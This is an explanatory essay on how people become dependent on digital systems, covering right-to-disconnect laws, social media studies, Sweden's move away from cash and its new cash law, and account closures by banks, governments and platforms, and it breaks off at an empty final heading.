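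Australia's law took effect for larger employers in August 2024 and for small ones a year later. It gives individual employees the right to refuse to read or answer work messages outside their hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. Whether a refusal is unreasonable depends on the reason for the contact, how disruptive it is, the employee's role and pay, and their family responsibilities. If the two sides can't settle a dispute, either can go to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, which can order the employer to stop. Chamakiotis and colleagues give maximum penalties of AU$18,780 for an individual and AU$93,900 for an employer. But these penalties are for breaking an order, so a manager can still send a message at night without breaking the law.

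Chamakiotis and colleagues argue that such laws are ineffective because they punish people who send messages after hours and take away flexibility that many jobs need. Their paper gives no measurements of the laws' effects, and the word "punitive" does not fit the French or Australian law well, since both leave employers and employees a lot of room to agree on late work.

Better evidence is scarce. In a 2023 Eurofound survey of workers in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain, those whose companies had a policy on disconnecting were more satisfied with their jobs, although most workers in the survey still received messages outside their hours. Companies that adopt such a policy may already have treated their staff better, so the comparison cannot show that the policy helped. In Australia, few disputes reached the Commission in the first year. Employers may have changed their behaviour, or employees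 may not have wanted to take their boss to a tribunal. The Australia Institute, a think tank, found that workers reported less unpaid overtime in 2024 than in 2023, but the law had only just come into force when it surveyed them.

A right to refuse would probably have modest effects, because each of the ten colleagues in the worked example could still answer and gain 2 points by doing so. It protects people more from a manager who openly punishes silence than from colleagues who compete to look keen. Portugal went further in 2021 by requiring employers not to contact staff during their rest time except in emergencies. A company can get a similar result by holding late messages until morning, as Yates advised insomniacs to do, so that someone working at three in the morning doesn't disturb anyone.

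The European Parliament called for an EU law on the right to disconnect in January 2021. Employers and unions tried to negotiate their own agreement but gave up in 2023, and the European Commission then consulted both sides in 2024 and 2025. Late in 2026 the EU still had no general right to disconnect. The Commission may include one in its planned Quality Jobs Act, but the Parliament and national governments would have to approve it, and countries would probably then have years to write it into their own laws.

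### Staying on social media because others do

People are also expected to be available outside work. Students interviewed for *Media mastery and digital devices* valued being connected but felt that others expected them to be available all the time. The best evidence that people can be trapped this way in their private lives comes from experiments on social media.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some answers could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly. They gave one price for leaving on their own and another for leaving if all the participating students at their university were paid to leave too. They also said whether they would want everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own, and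 how much they would pay for that or demand as compensation.

| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when fellow students also leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 64% | 48% |

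The first row uses economists' usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, which here compares using TikTok with being the only one without it. TikTok looks very valuable by that measure. When students could compare it with a campus where nobody had it, the average user would have paid to have it removed for everyone. Students without accounts would have paid even more, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Active users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

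To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or the sight of people staring at their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which people can give up without feeling excluded. Students put a clearly positive value on those even when everyone would lose them. Doubt that a mass deactivation would happen does not seem to explain the results either. On average, students gave the Instagram deactivation about a 45 per cent chance of happening, but those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value.

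Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in the version published in *American Economic Review*. The figures apply only to college students, whose social lives are unusually concentrated in one place, and to a four-week break. They are also averages. About half of Instagram's active users and over a third of TikTok's were better off with the platform than without it, and a ban would take away something they wanted.

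Even an agreement among students to leave TikTok would be hard to keep. With their classmates gone, users still wanted $40 to stay off it, presumably because they had friends elsewhere and liked the videos. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes one attempt to solve this kind of problem among parents. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

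### Using the phone more than one intended

People may also use their phones too much for reasons that have little to do with anyone else. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers tested whether use was habit-forming by paying one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a fall of 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so having cut down once made it easier to use less later.

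Another group could set daily time limits on apps, which were blocked once the limit was reached. Without being paid to, 89 per cent set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who were content with how much they scrolled would have no reason to pay for limits on it.

From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 per cent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on their economic model as well as their measurements. The effect also varied widely, adding less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

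The participants had answered Facebook advertisements and were not typical of American adults, although reweighting the sample to match the population made the estimate larger. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so a feature that people had to find in their phone's settings would probably have less effect. Allcott and colleagues note that people can override most built-in limits immediately. In the experiment, some participants had to wait between two and 20 minutes for more time. A delay like this lets people change their minds about a limit but gives the temptation time to pass.

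Using the apps less improved people's well-being only slightly. The paid group improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall measure, mainly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, which is small compared with estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users, which range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. But these larger estimates mostly use the method that Bursztyn and colleagues criticised, which does not account for the harm of being left out.

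In a 2025 trial, Noah Castelo and colleagues blocked all mobile internet on people's phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a computer, so friends and family could reach them as before. Half of the 467 participants had the block first, while the others waited their turn. In the first group, average phone use fell from more than five hours a day to less than three. Attention, mental health and well-being improved on average, and people spent more time exercising and meeting others in person.

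The researchers also reported that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This is weak evidence that the block worked, because 87.5 per cent would do so by chance if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall and the three were unrelated. The comparison between the groups is better evidence, though participants knew they had the block and may have expected to feel better. Only about a quarter kept it running for at least ten of the 14 days. Although they had volunteered, most found two weeks without mobile internet too inconvenient, or the temptation to use it too strong.

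Self-control problems and collective traps need different remedies. A time limit can help someone who scrolls for longer than she meant to, but it would not change what the lawyer's colleagues expect of her. Each problem can also make the other worse, as Allcott and colleagues point out, because one person's overuse makes it harder for others to stay away. The platforms profit from both. They test features such as endless feeds and autoplay to see what keeps people watching, which gives them some of the control that users have lost over their evenings. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial.

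### What people gain, and when heavy use is a choice

Being reachable also gives people control they did not have before. *Responsible autonomy* (2024) describes British professionals who worked from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many had more discretion, but their work also became more intense and spread into the rest of their lives. Many thought the trade was acceptable. For example, a mother might agree to answer a client at nine in the evening so that she can watch a swimming lesson in the afternoon.

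For families who live apart, a phone can be the only way to take part in each other's daily lives. Mirca Madianou and Daniel Miller studied Filipino mothers working in Britain and the children they had left in the Philippines. Cheap calls and messages let the mothers help with homework and settle quarrels, and they generally felt that this made them better parents. Some of the children were glad of the contact, but others felt that their mothers were watching them, so even in a loving family, the calls that gave a mother more control could be unwelcome to her child.

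Phones also make people safer. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, about half of American smartphone owners said that having their phone had helped in an emergency. In most emergencies, people need only a phone that can make calls, so safety is a better reason to carry a phone than to answer every message.

How long someone spends on a phone is therefore a poor guide to whether they have lost control. A grandfather on a three-hour video call may be doing exactly what he wants. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, about 42 per cent of people did not want to change how long they used their phones. The choices people make in advance are a better guide. Someone who sets a limit on Monday and resents it on Wednesday night has a problem with self-control, while someone who could set a limit but sees no need to is probably using the phone by choice.

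Even when people choose calmly in advance, they take other people's behaviour as given. The lawyer might decide every Monday to stay reachable all week, and be right to, because her firm expects it. To find out whether she wants this arrangement, researchers would have to ask what she would choose if her coworkers stopped being reachable too, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked their students. She would also need to be able to refuse and live with the consequences, which depends on more than her coworkers and friends, because she may need her phone to get into her bank account or use public services.

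## How did bank accounts and internet access become necessary for ordinary life?

Most people opened a bank account, got a payment card and later began banking online because each made life easier. At first they could easily refuse, but this became harder as employers, shops and public offices stopped offering the older alternatives. Someone without an account or internet connection may now struggle to receive wages or pay a bill.

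### From the pay packet to the login

Britain's Truck Act of 1831 required employers in many trades to pay manual workers in coin, because some had been paying them in goods or in tokens for a company shop. In 1960 Parliament allowed employers to pay wages into a bank account if the worker agreed, and in 1986 it abolished manual workers' right to insist on cash.

*The Origins of the Cashless Society* (Bátiz-Lazo, Karlsson and Thodenius, 2014) traces how wages moved into bank accounts in Sweden and Britain between about 1965 and 1985. Employers no longer had to count banknotes into envelopes and guard them until payday, and banks gained deposits. Workers still needed cash for shopping, so they now had to fetch it from a bank. Cash machines relieved the crowding at branches and, as Bátiz-Lazo points out, helped employers persuade more people to accept payment into an account.

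Cards and online banking later removed many of the remaining reasons to visit a branch. Banks then closed branches that had too few customers, and people who preferred to bank at a counter had to go online or travel further. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? has counted more than 6,000 branch closures since 2015.

Banking online also required a way to prove one's identity. Swedish banks introduced a shared electronic ID called BankID in 2003, and public authorities later accepted it for their own services. Many governments meanwhile made the internet the normal way to deal with them. Since 2014, Danish residents aged 15 and over have had to receive official letters in a digital mailbox unless they get an exemption. People in Britain normally apply online for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

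Each new service required people to already have the earlier ones. A Swede who wants to use BankID on her phone needs a suitable phone and a bank that will issue her the identification, which generally requires an account. As the alternatives disappear, she depends more on the bank, even if she wants nothing more from it than before. The social critic Ivan Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a technology that people have no practical way to live without.

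### How a shop stops taking cash

An invented shop shows how people can lose an option that nobody set out to take from them. The shop spends 600 a month on handling cash, including staff time and trips to the bank, and earns 20 per cent on its sales. If it refused cash, it would lose S in monthly sales to customers who would then go elsewhere. Accepting cash therefore pays only if:

0.2 × S ≥ 600, or S ≥ 3,000

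S is smaller than the shop's total cash sales, because many customers who pay in cash also have a card and would use it if they had to. The shop's position changes as more of them get one:

| Customers with cards | Cash sales | Sales lost if it refuses cash | Gain from accepting cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| Most | 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Nearly all | 5,000 | 2,000 | −200 |

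In the last row, the shop still takes 5,000 a month in cash, but it would save 200 a month by refusing cash. Suppose the 2,000 in lost sales came from twenty people who spent 100 each. They have not changed how they pay, but they lose the option of paying cash there because their neighbours got cards. If that option was worth more than 10 a month to each of them, together they lose more than the shop saves, but the shop has no reason to count their loss.

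When one shop refuses cash, cash also becomes less useful to carry, so more people get cards. Companies that collect and transport cash have fewer customers to share their costs, so they may charge each remaining shop more. If the cost of accepting cash rose from 600 to 800, the shop would need 4,000 in sales it would otherwise lose to cover it, and the shop in the middle row would only break even.

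Competition can slow the move away from cash. If three similar shops in a town refuse cash, the fourth may attract the 2,000 in sales that each of them loses, which is enough to justify accepting cash. Cash may then survive at that one shop, leaving the people who still use it dependent on the shop's prices and opening hours.

In 2017, the economist Niklas Arvidsson and his colleagues asked Swedish merchants when they expected to stop accepting cash. Almost all still took it, but Arvidsson (2018) reported from 741 replies that half would have stopped by 2025. He thought the share would probably be even higher, because the estimate left out rising costs and how shops and customers influence each other. Among small firms, at least, fewer stopped than he predicted. In a 2025 survey by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, 67 per cent of small businesses still accepted cash, although they estimated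 that it made up only 7 per cent of their customers' payments.

The invented figure of 600 also leaves out security risk, the reason small firms in the survey most often gave for giving up cash. The next most common reasons were the time it took and the difficulty of depositing their takings. A shop might refuse cash after a robbery even if accepting it was profitable.

### Sweden without cash

Sweden has moved further away from cash than almost any other country. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*, fifteen years ago 40 per cent of people had paid in cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. In 2025 it was 5 per cent, and about 92 per cent had paid by card, including cards stored on a phone. Swish, a payment app owned by Swedish banks, accounted for 2 per cent of these purchases, but 91 per cent of people had used it in the past month, for example to pay a friend or an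 online shop.

Many separate decisions made bank accounts necessary for ordinary life. Arvidsson (2019) lists twelve causes, including the payment of wages into accounts and a legal framework that allowed shops to refuse cash. Trade unions campaigned against cash because robberies endangered their members, and the tax authorities wanted sales they could trace. Banks had little reason to defend cash, since they made no profit from handling it.

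Most Swedes seem content to pay digitally. Seven in ten households say they could manage without cash, and the Riksbank considers digital payment faster and easier for the vast majority. Yet almost half of people regard the decline of cash as negative, up from 36 per cent in 2022. A person may prefer to pay by card and still want cash to work in an emergency. But cash can only work in an emergency if enough people use it in ordinary times, and few people use it just to keep it working for others.

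The new arrangement also makes people more dependent on a few companies. Sweden has no national card network, so nearly every card payment relies on Visa or Mastercard, both American. The Riksbank says BankID has made many people "very dependent on a single commercial operator". The government has asked the police to design and issue a state alternative, and the Riksbank wants people to be able to use it for payments.

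### Who is left out?

Swedes who cannot pay digitally have few ways to pay their bills. In January 2026 the country had only 32 locations where people could pay a bill over the counter without being customers of a particular bank, 95 per cent fewer than in 2017. This can cost up to 200 kronor (about €18) per bill. About 190 local savings bank branches also offer the service, but only to their own customers. Some people can post a payment order instead, though not every bank provides the forms.

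Nobody knows exactly how many people this affects. Berliner Zeitung's *Schweden holt jetzt das Bargeld zurück* cites a figure from a parliamentary debate of about half a million people who cannot pay digitally, many of them pensioners. That is close to one in twenty people in Sweden. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Bargeld-Wende in Schweden*, the campaign Kontantupproret ("the cash uprising") estimates that about a million people lack an account or digital skills, or have a disability. The campaign has an interest in a high number, and many disabled people pay digitally without difficulty.

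Age is at best a rough guide to who has trouble with digital services. In the Riksbank's survey, 60 per cent of Swedes over 65 had bought something online in the past month, compared with at least 80 per cent of younger people. Newly arrived immigrants and people with intellectual disabilities can also have trouble getting a BankID. Swedish law gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account, though banks can refuse or close accounts in some cases. The right does not cover BankID or Swish, so someone with an account may still be unable to log in to a service or split a restaurant bill.

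Many of these people rely on a relative. A daughter who pays her father's bills may have to take the original power of attorney to a branch so that the bank can check it is still valid. He gets his bills paid, but loses some privacy and has to trust her with his money. In December 2025, the Swedish government proposed a national register of such representatives, which would make it easier for her to help, though he would still depend on her.

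Disabled people face similar problems elsewhere. A survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits in the United States, found that about 4 per cent of the country's households had no bank account in 2023. Among working-age households with a disabled member, the figure was about 11 per cent. Since June 2025, EU rules have required banks and online shops to make new digital services accessible to disabled people, including those with impaired sight. The rules help people who want to use these services, but not those who have no phone or would rather not bank online.

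Worldwide, many more people lack access. The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2025* estimates that 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money provider, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025.

### What people without a bank gained

Digital payment can be a clear gain in control for someone who never had a bank account. The World Bank reports that the share of adults with an account in low- and middle-income countries rose from 42 per cent in 2011 to 75 per cent in 2024. Many of the new account holders had kept their savings at home, where thieves or relatives might take them, and had sent money to family by bus.

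The best-known case is M-Pesa, a service that the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. Users give cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits their phone. They can then send money by text message. The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri found in 2014 that when Kenyan households suffered a setback such as illness or a failed harvest, those without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7 per cent, while users hardly cut theirs. Friends and relatives far away could send users money quickly and cheaply.

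In 2016 Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2 per cent of the total, out of extreme poverty. They compared places where the number of agents grew faster with places where it grew more slowly. Critics have questioned this estimate, partly because agents may have set up where the local economy was already about to improve. The earlier finding is easier to accept because it also draws on how households coped with particular setbacks.

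An experiment in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh tested paying wages into bank accounts, as British and Swedish employers did in the 1960s. Women there worked on a public employment scheme, but the government often paid their wages into their husbands' accounts. Erica Field and colleagues reported in 2021 that women worked more, both on the scheme and elsewhere, when they received their own account, training in how to use it, and their wages paid directly into it. An account alone had much less effect. In this case, paying wages into a bank gave women control that their husbands had often held.

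Kenyans also became dependent on Safaricom, the company that helped them. It has long handled the great majority of the country's mobile payments, so a customer who dislikes its fees has few good alternatives.

### What happens when the systems fail

Three large outages in recent years had different causes:

| Outage | Length | Scale | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, 8 July 2022 | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers | Mobile and home internet, some emergency calls, debit payments across the country |
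| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | From a few hours to about 16 | More than 50 million people without power | Card terminals, cash machines, trains, lifts and much of the phone network |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | More than 17 million user reports to the monitoring site Downdetector | Apps, payment services and some banks' websites in many countries |

The Rogers outage began during an upgrade, when staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of the company's network. The core overloaded, and mobile and fixed-line services both failed because they shared it. Interac, which runs Canada's debit payments, also relied on Rogers, so even customers of rival phone companies could find that their debit cards did not work. Interac later arranged a second supplier.

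Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. In October 2025, its automated software for updating the internet address of a database in Virginia left the address blank, so other programs could not find the database. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts. They could not have prepared by choosing a bank more carefully, because few people know whose computers their bank rents. The 17 million reports do not show how many people were affected, because one person may report several services and most people never report anything.

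The blackout in Spain and Portugal was a harder test of cash, because cash machines and electric tills need power too. People with banknotes at home could still buy food from shopkeepers willing to add up by hand, but those who had planned to withdraw cash when they needed it could not. Cash also depends on companies to deliver it. In the summer of 2025 Bankomat, which runs most of Sweden's cash machines, ran into problems when it took over its own banknote deliveries, and at times up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service.

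Outages like these are rare, and almost everyone had service back within a day or so, so they are weak evidence that digital payment is unreliable. They are better evidence that customers can't easily switch to an alternative, because most could only wait during the failure, and the companies that had chosen the suppliers decided whether there would be a backup next time.

### What Sweden took back

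In March 2026 the Riksbank advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) in cash per adult, enough for about a week's food. It also recommended having cards from different networks and a mobile payment service. About eight in ten Swedes already had some cash at home, though 1,000 kronor is a lot for some poorer households to set aside.

Since 1 July 2026, most Swedish cardholders have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel when data connections fail. According to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, the customer inserts a physical card and enters the PIN. The chip can approve purchases up to a certain amount without contacting the bank, and the terminal stores the payment until the connection returns. The system is meant to cover disruptions of up to seven days. The terminal still needs electricity, and cards stored on phones don't work offline. In shops, 18 per cent of people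 had used a card stored on a phone for their last purchase. The Riksbank is studying an offline version of Swish.

A new law took effect on the same day. It requires food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts to accept cash, and banks to provide enough places for people to deposit it, according to the Riksdag's summary of its decision, *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. Other shops may still refuse cash. The Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains that Swedish businesses can mostly decide which payments to take, even though cash is legal tender.

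The duty to accept cash has many exceptions. Shops need not accept more than 25 coins, or cash for purchases above about 5,920 kronor, according to Do Rzeczy's *Bez gotówki ani rusz. Szwecja zmienia prawo, sklepy muszą przyjmować banknoty*. Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reports that they are also exempt if accepting cash would endanger staff or threaten the business's survival. One of the Coop chain's 800 shops has stayed cash-free after repeated robberies. No authority supervises the law, and a shop that ignores it faces no penalty.

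Sweden's Council on Legislation, which reviews bills before parliament votes, advised against the law as unnecessary and ineffective. About 97 per cent of food shops already accepted cash. The government replied that cash must work in everyday life if people are to rely on it in an emergency. The law may matter more in a few years, if food shops reach the point at which the invented shop stopped accepting cash. A shop in that position would have to keep accepting it at a loss of 200 a month, unless it could show that the loss threatened its survival. Retailers complain that a few businesses will now pay for a backup that benefits the whole country.

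A right to spend cash is also of limited use to someone who cannot get any. Dagens PS's *Ny lag att ta emot kontanter, men butiker nobbar redan sedlar* reports that Bankomat had about 2,200 cash machines in 2014 and now has fewer than 1,200. Banks must ensure that 99.7 per cent of the population lives within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash, but about 41 per cent of the places they count are ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can make withdrawals. The Riksbank wants stricter rules.

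The law also leaves out most public services. An official inquiry had proposed letting people pay in cash for passports, driving licences and vehicle inspections, and the Riksdag has asked the government to look into this again. A 2015 court ruling had already given patients the right to pay public healthcare charges in cash. PRO, a pensioners' organisation, wants the new duty to cover hospitals and buses too, according to 8 Sidor's *Ny lag om mynt och sedlar* (2026).

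Kontantupproret, founded in 2015 by Björn Eriksson, a former national police chief, had warned about exclusion for more than a decade before the law took effect. Eriksson attributes the government's change of course mainly to the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Reducing digital exclusion was also one of the law's stated aims, but people who could not pay digitally got much of what they had asked for only after the state decided it might need cash itself.

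## Who can cut a person off, and what can that person do about it?

A payment system failure affects everybody, so companies hurry to repair it. But when a bank closes one customer's account, nobody else is affected, and that customer has to sort it out alone. A self-employed plumber, for example, might use one account to receive payments, pay her taxes and repay the loan on her van. She needs it every day, while the bank might earn £60 a year from her. In Emerson's terms, the bank has a lot of power over her and she has almost none over it, even if the bank has never given her any trouble.

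### Does power matter if nobody uses it?

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks the plumber's position already makes her less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that he considers people free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". He uses the word "domination" for being subject to such power. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit finds this absurd, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow and nobody would stop it.

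"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not random. Some philosophers say that power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably limit it. Others, including Pettit, say that the people subject to it must have some control over it. On either view, a bank that must give reasons and answer to an outside judge dominates the plumber less than a bank that doesn't have to, even if both close the same number of accounts.

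The main reply is that only actual interference counts. As Moen describes this view, you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you, so the plumber has lost nothing until the bank acts. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a version of it, add that people are less free when interference is more likely, so they can say that the kind master's slave is unfree because he would suffer if he stopped obeying. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, argues that the slave suffers actual interference all along, just as prison walls restrict a prisoner who sits still. Pettit's view also has a problem with strangers. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* points out that if the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the idea may become far too broad.

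The reply seems right that, for most bank customers, a small chance of losing an account takes away much less freedom than having no account. But that chance can change without the customer doing anything, for example when the bank gets a new owner or the country gets a new president. Pettit's view better explains why people want a legal right even when they trust whoever is in charge now.

### Closed bank accounts

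People have very different protection depending on what they lose and who takes it away:

| Exclusion | Who decides | Usual ground | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closes an account (UK) | The bank | Suspected financial crime, an inactive account, or cost | 90 days under newer contracts, with exceptions for suspected crime | The bank's complaints process, then a free ombudsman |
| Government freeze (Canada, 2022) | The cabinet, then police and banks | Taking part in or funding a banned protest | None | No special procedure, only the courts |
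| Platform closes an account | Software, sometimes with a human reviewer | Breaking the platform's rules | Often none | The platform itself and, in the EU, an outside body |
| Internet shutdown | A government or army | National security, public safety, or preventing exam cheating | Often none | The courts, usually afterwards |

British banks must look for signs of money laundering and report their suspicions to the authorities. Telling a customer about a report can be a crime, because a launderer who was warned would move the money. An honest customer may therefore learn that her bank is closing her account but not why. The bank may also put a fraud warning on a database that it shares with other banks. The warning can last six years and lead them to turn her away too.

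Banks have a good reason to want this power. In 2021 a court fined NatWest about £265 million because it failed to stop a business customer from laundering hundreds of millions of pounds, some of which arrived in bin bags. But a penalty this large encourages banks to be too cautious. If the plumber's account triggers a warning and an investigation would cost £200, the bank would spend more than it earns from her in three years to find out whether she is honest. Closing the account is cheaper, and the bank doesn't pay for the work she loses.

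The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, gathered data from 34 firms for its 2023 report *UK Payment Accounts*. What the FCA called the central range of closures reached 3.4 per cent of personal accounts and 6.9 per cent of business accounts in a year, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*. These percentages include unused accounts. Separate FCA figures, released under freedom of information law, show closures rising from about 45,000 in 2016–17 to 343,000 in 2021–22. They do not show how many of those customers had done anything wrong.

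The FCA started its review after Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage. Farage used data protection law to obtain an internal file that discussed his political views, and NatWest's chief executive resigned. But the firms' data suggested that none had closed an account mainly for political reasons between July 2022 and June 2023, according to Credit Connect's *FCA sets out initial findings on bank account access and closures* (2023). This is weak reassurance because the firms were reporting on themselves and in a hurry. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA they feared that banks were more likely to reject applicants with Muslim-sounding names, a concern that affects many more people.

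Mortgage Solutions (2023) reports that British law gives people no universal right to a bank account. People who do not qualify for a standard account can apply for a basic one, which has no overdraft. Banks may turn away other customers because serving them would be unprofitable, but they may not refuse a basic account for that reason. Even so, firms in the central range declined up to 35.7 per cent of applications for basic accounts. Some of these applicants may have been fraudsters. Others probably lacked the right documents, and a right to an account does little to help people who cannot prove their identity.

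Britain now requires banks to give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific reason when they end a contract made since 28 April 2026. The plumber would have more time to find another bank and could dispute the reason. But the exceptions for suspected crime exclude many of the people who most need an explanation. Realtid's *Stängda konton* reports that some customers in Sweden lost both their accounts and their BankID without warning, so they also lost their usual way to log in to public services.

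In August 2025 President Trump signed an order on "fair banking" in the United States. It directs regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to drop a customer, and to look for banks that closed accounts over politics, religion or lawful business. Regulators can fine those banks. But the order gives customers no new right of appeal and leaves in place the duty to prevent money laundering. If the United States is like Britain, that duty is the most common reason for unwanted closures.

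### When the government orders the freeze

In early 2022 Canadian truckers and their supporters blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings to protest COVID-19 rules. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, and then ordered banks to stop serving anyone who took part in the banned protests or funded them. Police sent banks lists of names, and banks could also identify people themselves. Neither the police nor the banks needed a court order, and customers could not sue a bank that had acted in good faith.

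Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The account holders got no notice, and the government had not set up a way to challenge a mistake. Someone who shared an account with a protester could lose access to it without having taken part in the protest. The government ended the emergency after nine days, and banks released most of the money around then.

The government argued that the freezes helped persuade people to go home, which reduced the force police had to use. A public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the emergency had met the legal test, though he criticised the lack of a way to get accounts released. But in January 2024 the Federal Court found that the government lacked the authority to declare the emergency and had violated the rights of people whose accounts banks froze, as JURIST (2024) reports. An appeal court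 upheld the ruling on the emergency in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The judges were unanimous, but Schmitz (2026), in *FCA rejects Ottawa’s ‘expansive’ view of cabinet authority*, noted that the case might still reach the Supreme Court.

These rulings came far too late to help anyone buy groceries while accounts were frozen in February 2022. They may help future protesters more, because governments now know they could lose in court if they freeze accounts this way.

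### Accounts closed by automated checks

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures for the doctor. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He lost his email, his photographs and his phone number, because Google was also his phone company. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022.

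Even a very accurate check can produce many such mistakes. Suppose that a platform has a million users, of whom 1,000 are abusing it. Its software catches 95 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 1,000 | 950 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 4,995 |

About five in six flagged users have done nothing wrong, because innocent users far outnumber guilty ones. If human reviewers correct nine in ten of these mistakes, about 500 innocent people still lose their accounts.

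Platforms cannot simply wait until they are certain before cutting someone off, because a fraudster can rob more people in the meantime. They also worry that detailed explanations will teach spammers how to avoid detection. The EU's Digital Services Act still requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend or close an account for breaking their rules. Users have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. They can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints.

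The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. This suggests that outside review corrects mistakes that the platforms' own complaint systems miss, though 52 per cent is not the error rate for all decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The number of disputes is also tiny for platforms with hundreds of millions of European users, and most were probably about single posts rather than whole accounts.

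### Internet shutdowns

A government can also disconnect a whole town or country. The digital rights group Access Now publishes the best-known annual count of these shutdowns. Its latest report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar and India together accounted for just over half. Armed conflict was the most common setting, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability, with 64.

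Access Now and its partners count shutdowns using technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. They may miss shutdowns in places that few outsiders can reach, and they add older cases when they learn of them, so the small rise since 2024 may not be real. Their count is also a poor measure of how much people suffered, because they include blocks on single apps and count each exam period as one shutdown. Iraq's six shutdowns in 2025 covered 36 separate nationwide disruptions. The Internet Society (2026) had to audit and update its own records for a report on the years since 2019.

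Governments usually say that shutdowns protect national security or public safety. Rumours can spread violence, so a short, local shutdown might sometimes save lives. But Jan Rydzak compared Indian districts in 2016 and found that violent protests tended to increase during shutdowns. People also lose information they need to stay safe. A humanitarian worker in Myanmar told reporters that people there ran for shelter whenever the phone signal dropped, because it often meant an air strike was coming.

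Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests, which makes them hard to challenge. Some people have still gone to court. A West African regional court ruled in 2025 that Senegal had broken the law by cutting off the internet, and campaigners in Kenya have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court. As in Canada, a court can rule against a government, but usually only after the connection is back. Some people can get around a shutdown with satellite internet, but authorities and armed groups cut that off 14 times in 2025, up from four the year before.

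### The judges in The Hague

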